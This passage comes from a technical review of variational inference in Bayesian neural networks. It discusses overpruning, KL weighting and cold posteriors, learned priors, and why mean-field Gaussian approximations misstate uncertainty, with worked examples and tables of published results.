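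The saving is easy to calculate. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so each hidden unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Suppose that a working unit has σ = 0.1 for every weight and that switching it off requires σ = 0.01 on the outgoing weight. Ignoring the cost of the means, the KL terms in nats are:

| | Working unit | Unit switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 13 incoming weights | 23.5 | 0 |
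| 1 outgoing weight | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Total | 25.3 | 4.1 |

Unless the unit improves the total log-likelihood by more than 21 nats, the ELBO is higher without it.

Some pruning is harmless if the network has spare units, but Trippe and Turner found that it led to underfitting. The NLL of the averaged prediction fell and then rose slightly on both the training and test data. In their simulations initialized at the true weights, more units switched off when there were fewer examples, and the learned functions were reduced to a few steps. With so little data, the exact posterior would be very uncertain about the outgoing weights rather than confident that they are zero.

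Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, proved that in a linear network with one hidden layer, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a single output, at most one hidden unit has non-zero means at the best ELBO. One unit is enough to represent any linear function with a single output, so losing the others matters less here than in a non-linear network.

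The first sign of overpruning is a group of hidden units whose incoming weights have a total KL near zero, well separated from the other units in a histogram of these totals. If the means and σ of the units' outgoing weights are also close to zero, the units are off. A final check is to set those outgoing weights to exactly zero, which should leave the predictions almost unchanged. Some researchers use overpruning to compress networks, but Trippe and Turner consider it a shortcoming of variational inference. Fixing σ at a tuned value means the objective no longer rewards switching units off, because the incoming weights can no longer return to the prior. However, σ then no longer shows which weights the data have determined.

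### KL warm-up and a smaller KL weight

KL warm-up multiplies the KL term by a factor λ that rises from 0 to 1 early in training, so the means can fit the data before the full penalty applies. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) used a related objective and raised λ over the first 10% of epochs, because training could otherwise settle on a solution that did not explain the data. Its experiments on large datasets left out warm-up, which brought no benefit there.

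Warm-up still ends by optimizing the ELBO, so it sacrifices little, but it also cannot help if the network with the best ELBO ignores the data. In the million-weight network, the full KL penalty of 36 nats per example applies as soon as λ reaches 1. Warm-up also risks making σ very small, because almost nothing stops it from shrinking while λ is near zero, and a very small σ takes many steps to grow back.

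A more drastic remedy is to keep λ below 1 throughout training. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) calls this KL annealing too, so it is important to check a paper's final λ. Multiplying the KL term by λ has the same effect as training on a dataset in which every example appears 1/λ times. The table shows the consequences for the million-weight network. The last column is for a weight with a curvature of 0.002.

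| λ | Equivalent number of examples | Penalty per example if every σ is 0.1 | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 36 nats | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 3.6 nats | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 5 million | 0.36 nats | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 50 million | 0.04 nats | 0.003 |

A small λ lets the network learn, but it also narrows the learned distribution, as though there were far more data than there are. As λ approaches zero, the weight samples become identical, and the variational network becomes an ordinary network that takes S times as much computation to use.

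Small values of λ have long been common. Wenzel and colleagues found earlier variational papers that used 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, and one that used values between 0.00001 and 0.001. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) still includes such a factor for graph neural networks, and the optimiser IVON has an effective sample size that serves the same purpose.

Other researchers calculate λ from the size of the model. For shallow networks, *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) scales λ inversely with the number of hidden units. Harvey and colleagues recommend λ = N/D, which makes the penalty per example equal to the average KL term per weight. In the million-weight example, λ is 0.05 and the penalty is 1.81 nats, which is now less than the 2.2 nats that a good fit gains over guessing. Harvey and colleagues tested the rule with one σ shared by all weights and expect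 it to work reasonably well with a separate σ for each. In their regression example, the predicted variance was close to the exact variance near the data but too low far from it.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa showed that no rule of this kind can put everything right, at least in wide linear networks. They let λ fall as a power of the number of hidden units H and compared the results with the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network. These are the limits at one test input in a simulation with 40 training examples:

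| How λ depends on H | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, no reweighting | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Falls more slowly than 1/√H | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/√H, best constant | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Falls faster than 1/√H but more slowly than 1/H | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/H, best constant | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Falls faster than 1/H | 2.05 | 0 |

The prior has mean 0 and variance 0.50, and 2.05 is the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. A λ small enough to correct the variance makes the mean overshoot. Rules that make λ proportional to 1/H can therefore recover the right variance only around an unregularised prediction. The proof does not cover non-linear or deeper networks, but it is a good reason to check the predicted means and variances separately.

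### Changing the prior

A better prior can reduce the KL term without changing λ. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the ELBO is highest when

s² = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)

over the weights that share the prior. The program can apply this formula after every epoch, separately for each layer if it wishes, so there is no need to search for s.

Suppose the million weights have σ = 0.1 and means with a typical size of 0.1. The formula gives s = 0.14, which reduces the average KL term from 1.81 to 0.35 nats per weight and the penalty from 36 to 6.9 nats per example. That is still three times the loss from guessing. If all weights have the same σ, the average KL term under the best s is ½ log(1 + r²), where r is the typical size of the means divided by σ. Keeping this below 0.11 nats requires r < 0.5. Learning the scale therefore removes the penalty for having small weights, but a penalty remains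 when σ is small relative to the means.

Like a prior centred on trained weights, a learned prior uses the training data twice, so the posterior may be too narrow. Blundell and colleagues got bad results with a learned prior, which fits Harvey and colleagues' finding that the ordinary ELBO also leads to prior scales that underfit. Learning the scale worked well when Harvey and colleagues set λ = N/D. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-10, a grid search for an ordinary network took 144 runs and 88.5 hours, while their method took four runs, to choose a learning rate, and 2.2 hours. Accuracy was similar or better across their experiments.

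The prior's shape may matter as well as its scale. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for a ResNet-20 from a standard normal prior and found that each draw assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. A KL term that pulls the weights toward this prior therefore pulls the network toward poor classifiers. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, summarise experiments by Fortuin and colleagues with heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights. These priors improved predictions more in fully connected networks than in convolutional networks, which gained more from priors with correlations between weights. Work on new shapes continues, for example in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). The KL term for such priors often has no closed form, so the program must estimate it from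 weight samples. These priors also add settings to tune.

### Cold posteriors

If mean-field Gaussians were the only problem, a more accurate approximation to the weight posterior would not need reweighting. Wenzel and colleagues tested this with a sampling method that follows noisy minibatch gradients through the space of weights. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, this one changes the distribution over weights. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, a posterior with T < 1 is called cold, and as T approaches zero only the most probable weights remain.

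With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian posterior (temperature T = 1) predicted worse than a single ordinary network (92.2% accuracy). Accuracy and NLL improved clearly once T was below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged prediction was better than both the ordinary network and the Bayesian posterior. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Larger networks needed lower temperatures.

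A cold posterior differs from a smaller KL weight because lowering the temperature T sharpens both the likelihood and the prior, while lowering the KL weight λ sharpens only the likelihood. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, shows that for Gaussian priors, a cold posterior with temperature T and prior scale s equals the posterior with λ = T and prior scale s√T. For example, T = 0.01 with s = 1 is the same as λ = 0.01 with s = 0.1. Tuning λ and s together therefore covers both cases, but lowering λ alone also weakens the prior's pull on the means.

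### Why might cooling help?

Bayes' rule gives the best average predictions if the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, so if cooling improves predictions, at least one of these conditions fails. Wenzel and colleagues first looked for errors in the sampling. In small networks with simulated data, their sampler agreed with HMC and worked best at T = 1. On the real tasks, cooling still helped when they changed the minibatch size or the prior's variance.

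Data augmentation seemed a likely cause of the cold posterior effect. The network trains on flipped and shifted copies of each image, which the likelihood has no proper way of counting. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that switching augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code removed the effect on CIFAR-10. HMC runs on film reviews, a task without augmentation, also gave the best accuracy and NLL at T = 1. But Wenzel and colleagues had found the effect on the same reviews, using a different sampler and a wider prior. Noci and colleagues conclude that augmentation is sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary.

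Another explanation is that the likelihood allows for too much label noise. Benchmark images are usually easy to recognise, and Adlam, Snoek and Smith argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in their labels. Aitchison also models how these datasets are made. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if S labellers agree (here S is the number of labellers, not weight samples). If each has a 0.9 chance of choosing "cat" and a 0.1 chance of choosing "dog", four labellers agree on "cat" with probability 0.656 and on "dog" with probability 0.0001. The label is therefore much more reliable than one person's opinion, and the right likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S, which corresponds to λ = 1/S.

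Aitchison tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that about 50 people had each labelled. Cooling helped a great deal when training used one label per image, but very little when it used all 50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which is much like cooling. In a more direct test on galaxy photographs, cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on images chosen for high agreement between labellers, compared with about 20% on randomly chosen images. Adding enough random errors to CIFAR-10 labels reversed the effect. However, Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect in a real curated dataset, although simulating strong curation did produce one.

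If label noise is the problem, another option is to correct the likelihood itself. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) describes a classification model that represents label noise explicitly and shows no cold posterior effect, even with data augmentation.

Poor priors are a third possible cause of the cold posterior effect. A prior has less influence as data accumulate, so a bad one should do most harm when the training set is small. Noci and colleagues therefore varied the size of the training set, and their results strongly linked the effect to the prior. They could also produce the effect with augmentation, curation or a bad prior alone, so they do not expect one simple fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that whenever cooling improves predictions, whatever the cause, the original posterior was underfitting.

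The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian networks trained to play simple video games performed better at lower temperatures, averaged over 50 random seeds.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation for variational networks, which applies even when the prior and likelihood are correct. Its setting is linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. Suppose all training inputs lie along the line x₁ = x₂, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Let the posterior variance be 0.01 along the line and 1 perpendicular to it. A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the resulting correlation between the weights, and the best one gives each weight a variance of 0.0198. Its predictions are therefore too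 uncertain for inputs like the training data and far too certain for inputs in the perpendicular direction.

With more weights the error on familiar inputs grows, because the same information is spread over all of them:

| Weights | Exact variance on familiar inputs | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.011 |

In this setting, cooling multiplies every variance by T and does not change the means, so it can correct the error exactly for familiar inputs. Lowering λ would also change the means. On real regression datasets, again with a model that is linear in its weights, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 brought predictions closest to the exact ones on ordinary test data. For data unlike the training set, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. For neural networks, they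 give only a small illustration, in which a network with 512 units per layer produced much wider intervals than one with 16.

### Does a higher ELBO mean better predictions?

With λ = 1, the ELBO is the right quantity for comparing two training runs of the same model and prior, but in large networks it is a poor guide to anything else. In Harvey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network with 28.6% accuracy had a higher ELBO than the one with 87.3% accuracy, across a range of prior scales.

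More flexible distributions can also reach a higher ELBO, but Trippe and Turner found that they often gave worse predictions. They compared Gaussians with a fixed σ, with a learned σ for each weight, and with correlations between all the weights in a layer. Each family contains the one before it. The table gives the test NLL for four of their six datasets. The differences on the other two were small.

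| Dataset | Fixed σ | Learned σ | Correlated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| Concrete | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Yacht | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

The last column may look worse than it should, because the correlated version could not use local reparameterisation and so trained with noisier gradients. Overpruning better explains the difference between the first two columns, because a fixed σ prevents it.

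The ELBO has worked better in models with few parameters relative to the data. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have used it for decades to choose settings for mixture models, Gaussian processes and small networks. Once λ differs from 1, though, researchers can no longer rank the settings by its value, because a smaller λ reduces the penalty on any given q and so automatically improves the training objective.

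### Choosing the weight on validation data

Validation NLL does not have this problem, because it scores only the predictions. A reasonable search runs as follows:

1. Check the scaling of the KL term with λ = 1, and choose s by the formula above or from a few values.
2. Train with λ = 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, using warm-up if early training is unstable.
3. For each λ, average the predicted probabilities over as many weight samples as the finished system will use, and compute the NLL of the average on validation data.
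4. If several values score about the same, keep the largest λ, which leaves the most variation between weight samples.
5. Retune s at the chosen λ.

Computing the validation NLL with every weight set to its mean is also useful. If it is as good as the NLL of predictions averaged over weight samples, sampling doesn't improve the predicted probabilities, and a single forward pass would do as well. Harvey and colleagues found similar accuracy with the means and with ten samples, but accuracy alone can't show whether sampling helps, because overconfident predictions can be as accurate as well-calibrated ones.

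If the best λ is at the bottom of the range, extending the search may improve the score further, but Aitchison advises caution. Needing very strong reweighting may point to a fault in the prior or the approximation, and the uncertainty estimates will remain unreliable until that fault is fixed.

Tuning λ on ordinary validation data also finds the best value only for ordinary inputs. Odgers and colleagues' regression results suggest that a mean-field network needs a higher temperature on unfamiliar data. By contrast, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that cooling made HMC predictions more robust to noise in test images. Anyone who expects dataset shift should therefore include shifted examples in the validation set and compare the NLL on them separately.

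## Why independent Gaussian weights can approximate the posterior badly

Better training settings cannot fix every poor variational fit. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) sets out two requirements for a good fit. The chosen family of distributions must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must select it. More tuning may help if the optimiser stops short of the highest ELBO. But the mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO can also be a poor approximation, either because the family contains nothing better or because the better ones have a lower ELBO. In that case, only a different family, network or objective will help.

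### Two correlated weights

Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is close to −x₁ throughout the training data. The data then determine the difference w₁ − w₂ well but leave the sum almost free. Let the posterior be Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each weight and correlation ρ between them. For a mean-field Gaussian with the right means and variances v₁ and v₂,

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ½ [ (v₁ + v₂)/(σ²(1 − ρ²)) − 2 − log(v₁v₂) + log(σ⁴(1 − ρ²)) ]

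Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = σ²(1 − ρ²), and v₂ is the same. At ρ = 0.95 the fitted standard deviation is only 0.31σ. This is the standard deviation w₁ would have if w₂ were known exactly, so the fit leaves out the uncertainty the weights share.

The table gives the fitted standard deviations as multiples of the true ones.

| ρ | Each weight | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
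| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

The approximation understates the uncertainty in each weight and in their sum, but overstates the uncertainty in their difference. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regression.

A wider q would have a lower ELBO. If each weight had its true variance σ², the sampled differences would have 20 times the right variance at ρ = 0.95, and many samples would fit the data badly. KL(q ‖ posterior) averages over samples from q, so these samples would raise it from 1.16 to 8.09 nats. Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), would give each weight the variance σ², but computing that divergence requires samples from the posterior.

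Margossian (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved in general that a factorised Gaussian approximating a correlated one underestimates both the variances of the components and the overall entropy. The entropy error can be small even when the variance errors are large. Suppose 1,000 weights each have a correlation of 0.5 with every other weight. The mean-field fit halves every variance, yet its divergence from the posterior is only 3.0 nats in total, or 0.003 per weight. An ELBO very close to the log evidence therefore does not guarantee that the variances are right.

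### One solution out of many

A neural network's posterior usually has many separate peaks. If it has two equal peaks far apart, a Gaussian that covers only one has a divergence from the posterior of log 2 = 0.69 nats. If the peaks are ten standard deviations apart, a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of 3.7 nats, because its samples often fall in the empty region between them. Variational training therefore settles on one peak.

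When the peaks are closer together, the best fit can lie between them. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two, starting it on one of the peaks. The fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint and became wider than either peak when the peaks were up to about five standard deviations apart. At larger separations, it stayed on the peak where it started.

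Some of a network's peaks represent different functions, and settling on one of them loses the variety that a deep ensemble gets from separate starts. Many others represent the same function, because exchanging two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes nothing in the output. A layer of 50 units has 50! orderings, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Choosing one of these equivalent peaks loses nothing, but averaging two of them can be disastrous. Consider a network with two hidden units,

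f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give f(x) = |x|, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. The two solutions are 2.8 apart. If the posterior standard deviation around each is 0.1, they are 28 standard deviations apart and a Gaussian will centre on one of them. If the standard deviation is 1, which is more likely with few data, they are only 2.8 standard deviations apart and the Gaussian will probably centre on the useless midpoint.

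Gelberg and colleagues proved that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer, so width makes this more likely. They address it by averaging q over all orderings of the hidden units. The averaged q always fits the posterior better. Only the KL term in the training objective has to change, and they estimate it without enumerating the orderings. In their experiments, the averaged q predicted better than an ordinary mean-field Gaussian.

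### How equivalent solutions favour the prior

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, showed that equivalent solutions can harm a variational fit even when it does not lie between them. They compared q with a version averaged over all equivalent weights. Under their conditions the two fit the data equally well, but q's ELBO is lower by the KL divergence from q to the averaged version, which they call the invariance gap. The gap is zero when q equals the prior, because reordering the units then leaves q unchanged. Maximizing the ELBO therefore pushes q toward the prior more than it would without the gap.

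The gap due to reordering hidden units is at most the log of the number of orderings, which is 148 nats for 50 units. That is 0.3 nats per example with 500 training examples but only 0.003 with 50,000, so reordering alone cannot explain underfitting on large datasets.

Continuous changes to the weights that don't affect the output can matter much more. Kurle and colleagues analysed a model that predicts the average of K weights, so any change that preserves the average leaves the prediction the same. Suppose there are ten observations, all equal to 1, with a noise variance of 1, and the prior gives the average a variance of 1. The exact posterior reduces this variance to 1/11 by making only the average more certain. Independent weights can reach 1/11 only if every weight becomes more certain, which adds 0.74 nats per weight to the KL term. With 1,000 weights, the total is 744 nats, whereas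 fitting the ten observations perfectly would raise the expected log-likelihood by at most 10 nats. The best mean-field fit therefore has a predicted variance of 0.99, almost the same as the prior's.

Odgers and colleagues measured this effect of width. The analysis by Kurle and colleagues also suggests a possible remedy. If the objective accounted for the invariance gap, the same independent weights would give exactly the right predictions. However, Kurle and colleagues have not found an efficient way to calculate the gap for a layered network, where each unit's incoming weights can move at right angles to its input without changing its output for that input.

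### Samples far from the mean

If d independent Gaussian weights have the same σ, a sample's squared distance from the mean is a sum of d terms that average σ², so for large d the distance is close to σ√d. A 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2.36 million weights, so √d is 1,536. With σ = 0.01, almost all samples lie about 15.4 from the mean, and two samples are typically 21.7 apart. The vector of means has a length of about 22.6 under ordinary initialisation, so noise that looks negligible for one weight moves the whole layer by about two-thirds of that length.

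The probability density is highest at the mean, but the volume available at distance r from the mean grows as r to the power d − 1. In high dimensions this growth outweighs the falling density until r is near σ√d, so most of the probability lies in a thin shell around that radius. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* compares this shell to a soap bubble and attributes the exploding gradient noise in large variational networks to it.

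An exact Gaussian posterior would have such a shell too, so the distance alone does not make an approximation bad. Independent noise is a problem because it points in random directions. A correlated posterior can spread widely in directions that hardly affect the predictions, but a mean-field Gaussian that spreads as widely also changes the combinations of weights that the data determine.

The radial method keeps the random directions but shortens the distance. For each layer, it samples

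w = μ + σ ∘ (ε/‖ε‖) × r

where ε is a vector of standard normal numbers and r is the absolute value of one more such number. Dividing by the length ‖ε‖ leaves only a direction. If every σ is equal, the average distance from the mean is 0.8σ, whatever the number of weights. The extra computation is tiny.

The paper tested the method by training networks of about 15 million weights to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of retinas. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The second column excludes the 30% of images with the least certain predictions, as if a clinic had referred them to an expert.

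| | All images | 30% referred | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 63.6% | 62.6% | 16.0 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, adjusted | 93.9% | 96.4% | 16.0 |
| Radial network | 94.3% | 96.8% | 16.2 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 93.9% | 97.2% | 16.8 |

The adjusted version started from trained means with a very small σ and stopped early. It came within half a percentage point of the radial network, so poor training caused most of the failure in the first row. The radial method's main advantage was needing less careful tuning. In a smaller version of the task with 86 randomly chosen settings, 44% of radial networks reached a good score, compared with 11% of mean-field networks.

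It is also unclear how much the new shape matters. Each weight in a radial network has a standard deviation of σ/√d, so for the same σ the noise is far smaller than in a mean-field Gaussian. The paper notes that a very tight prior might also help the Gaussian version, but does not test one.

### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

For networks with one hidden layer, Foong and colleagues proved that some posteriors are out of reach for every mean-field Gaussian. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with rectified linear units. Take two inputs p and q and a third input r on the line between them. If the line passes through the origin and r is nearer the origin than p and q are, then

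Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same bound holds if the line crosses one of the planes x_d = 0 at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 at two points, p and q, which lie in clusters of training data on opposite sides of the origin. The predicted standard deviation at the origin can then be at most 0.14, however wide the gap between the clusters. Most engineers standardise the inputs, which puts the origin in the middle of the data. Changing the prior, optimiser or KL weight cannot remove this limit, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights' means and standard deviations.

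Independence of the output weights is the main reason. For fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output is

Var f(x) = Σ Var(vᵢ) × hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

where vᵢ are the output weights, hᵢ(x) the hidden units' values and b the output bias. Each hᵢ(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so the sum is convex and cannot form a hump between two low points. Correlated output weights would add negative terms, which make a hump possible. The full proof also has to handle the uncertainty in the first layer.

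Exact inference does produce higher uncertainty between clusters of data. On a small dataset with two clusters, predictions from both HMC and the exact solution for an infinitely wide network were much more uncertain between the clusters than near them, while the mean-field network's predictions were equally uncertain in both places.

The theorem does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field network of this depth can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily well on a bounded region. In their construction, one unit in the last hidden layer computes the desired mean and another computes the desired standard deviation. The first unit's output weight is almost fixed at 1. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so that unit adds noise with the desired standard deviation.

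Training did not find such solutions in their experiments. Deeper networks often gave standard deviations ten times too small between the clusters. Even when training began from a network with the right variances, maximising the ELBO removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters, so the objective was at least partly responsible. By contrast, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* shows a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units that kept its uncertainty in the gap on a synthetic dataset. Training can therefore find such a solution, but one example does not show how often it does.

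The defect can make uncertainty estimates so poor that using them gives worse results than ignoring them. Foong and colleagues used measurements of ship propulsion systems to test active learning, which repeatedly labels the example the model is least certain about and adds it to the training data. Each model started with five labelled examples and ended with 55. The table gives root mean squared errors on test data, where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. "Exact" means exact inference in the infinitely wide network.

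| Hidden layers | Exact, chosen by uncertainty | Exact, chosen at random | Mean-field, chosen by uncertainty | Mean-field, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, active learning using the mean-field network never selected points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and the error was six times higher than when points were selected at random. The researchers chose this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the failure is. In low-dimensional regression, one can check for the problem by plotting the predicted standard deviation along a line between two clusters.

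### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the predictions of the mean-field Gaussian with the best ELBO converge to those of the prior as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The predictions of the same network's exact posterior still depend on the data in this limit.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth, a fixed dataset and Gaussian noise of constant variance. The prior on every weight is standard normal, and the network divides each layer's sums by the square root of the number of inputs to that layer. The activation function must be odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) and have a bounded slope. The hyperbolic tangent meets both conditions, and an extended version of the theorem covers the sigmoid. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues proved only that the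 mean and variance of the network's output converge to the prior's.

The proof combines two limits. A fixed dataset can justify only a limited KL term, whatever the width. And a limited KL term allows only small means, because each mean adds half its square. For one hidden layer of H units and D inputs, the mean prediction obeys

|mean of f(x)| ≤ ⅔ × √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/H) × KL

If the KL term is 10 nats and the inputs have a typical size of 1, the limit is 0.94 for 100 hidden units, 0.094 for 10,000 and 0.0094 for a million.

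The permitted KL term can grow in proportion to the number of examples, so larger datasets require much wider networks before the theorem guarantees a collapse. With one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, the width must be well above a million for this guarantee. Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size. Their experiments showed the effect at much smaller widths, though on tiny problems. With two observations, at −1 and 1, networks with more than 1,000 hidden units predicted values within about 0.01 of zero.

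Rectified linear units are not odd functions, and networks that use them can escape the collapse. The units' average output under the prior is positive and varies with the input. If all H output weights have a mean of 1/√H, these averages add up to a useful prediction, while the KL term rises by only half a nat, whatever the width. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which such means keep the predictions away from the prior. However, wider rectified linear networks still fitted the data worse on all the datasets they tried.

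### Does depth make correlations unnecessary?

*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argued that independent weights are much less restrictive in deep networks than in shallow ones, because multiplying layers together creates correlations. For example, in the network y = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the effective weights on the inputs are ab₁ and ab₂. If a, b₁ and b₂ are independent, a has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and b₁ and b₂ each have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, then the effective weights have a correlation of 0.95 because both contain a.

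Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights in a linear network can produce non-zero correlations between all pairs of effective weights. They extended this to networks with piecewise-linear activations that never switch off completely. For networks with at least two hidden layers and enough width, they also proved that some mean-field Gaussian can match the exact distribution of predictions at each input as closely as desired. They warn that training may not find this Gaussian, because it can require very small weight variances and so may have a low ELBO.

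They collected published ImageNet results as indirect evidence about trained networks. VOGN is a variational method. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training.

| Network and method | Covariance | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18, Noisy K-FAC | Matrix Gaussian | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
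| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

The ResNet-18 rows differ in training method as well as covariance, so the SWAG rows give a clearer comparison of covariances. In the SWAG rows, including correlations made little difference to accuracy but halved ECE. This is better evidence that independent weights are good enough for accurate classification than that correlations no longer matter for uncertainty.

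The theorems do not contradict one another, because they concern different members of the mean-field family:

| Result | Main conditions | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Variance cannot rise much between clusters | One hidden layer, rectified linear units | Every mean-field Gaussian |
| Predictions can match the exact ones | Two or more hidden layers, enough width | At least one mean-field Gaussian |
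| Predictions return to the prior | Odd activation, Gaussian noise, width tending to infinity | The mean-field Gaussian with the best ELBO |

Kurle and colleagues reconcile the last two results in the same way, by pointing out that a good distribution can exist without being the one that maximizes the ELBO. The remaining disagreement is about what training finds in deep networks of ordinary width. Farquhar and colleagues relied mainly on classification scores, while Foong and colleagues compared variances with exact ones in small regression problems. A network can score well on classification and still have inaccurate variances, especially if most test images resemble the training set. Depth is therefore a good reason to use independent weights in an image classifier, but not to trust the resulting variances far from the data.

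### Gaussians with correlations

A Gaussian with nonzero covariances between weights can represent their correlations. The table lists the number of means and covariance parameters for a layer with K inputs and K units. The low-rank Gaussian adds R directions of correlation to independent variances.

| Family | Parameters | K = 1,000, R = 10 | Correlations it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 2K² | 2 million | None |
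| Matrix | 2K² + K | 2.001 million | One pattern across inputs and one across units |
| Low-rank | (2 + R)K² | 12 million | R patterns across the whole layer |
| Full | K² + K²(K² + 1)/2 | 500 billion | All within the layer |

The full Gaussian would fit the two-weight example exactly, but it is too large for all but very small networks. The matrix Gaussian stores hardly more numbers than the mean-field Gaussian. Its covariance between two weights is the product of a number for their inputs and a number for their units, so the incoming weights of every unit must have the same pattern of correlation. Its main disadvantage is the extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues list computation per layer that grows with K³, compared with K² for independent weights, and report that even efficient versions take more than twice as long per epoch.

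A low-rank Gaussian q can have its low-rank term in the covariance, which widens q in a few directions, or in the precision (the inverse of the covariance), which narrows q in a few directions. When the data determine only a few combinations of many weights, the posterior is narrow in a few directions and wide in the rest. In the model that predicts the average of K weights, adding one direction to the precision reproduces the posterior exactly, but adding one to the covariance cannot when K is three or more.

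Trippe and Turner's overpruning experiments showed that a more flexible approximation does not guarantee better predictions. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, Farquhar and colleagues found that a full-covariance Gaussian beat independent weights in networks with one hidden layer, but not in deeper ones. Rank-1 distributions instead treat far fewer quantities as uncertain, which avoids many of the equivalent solutions.

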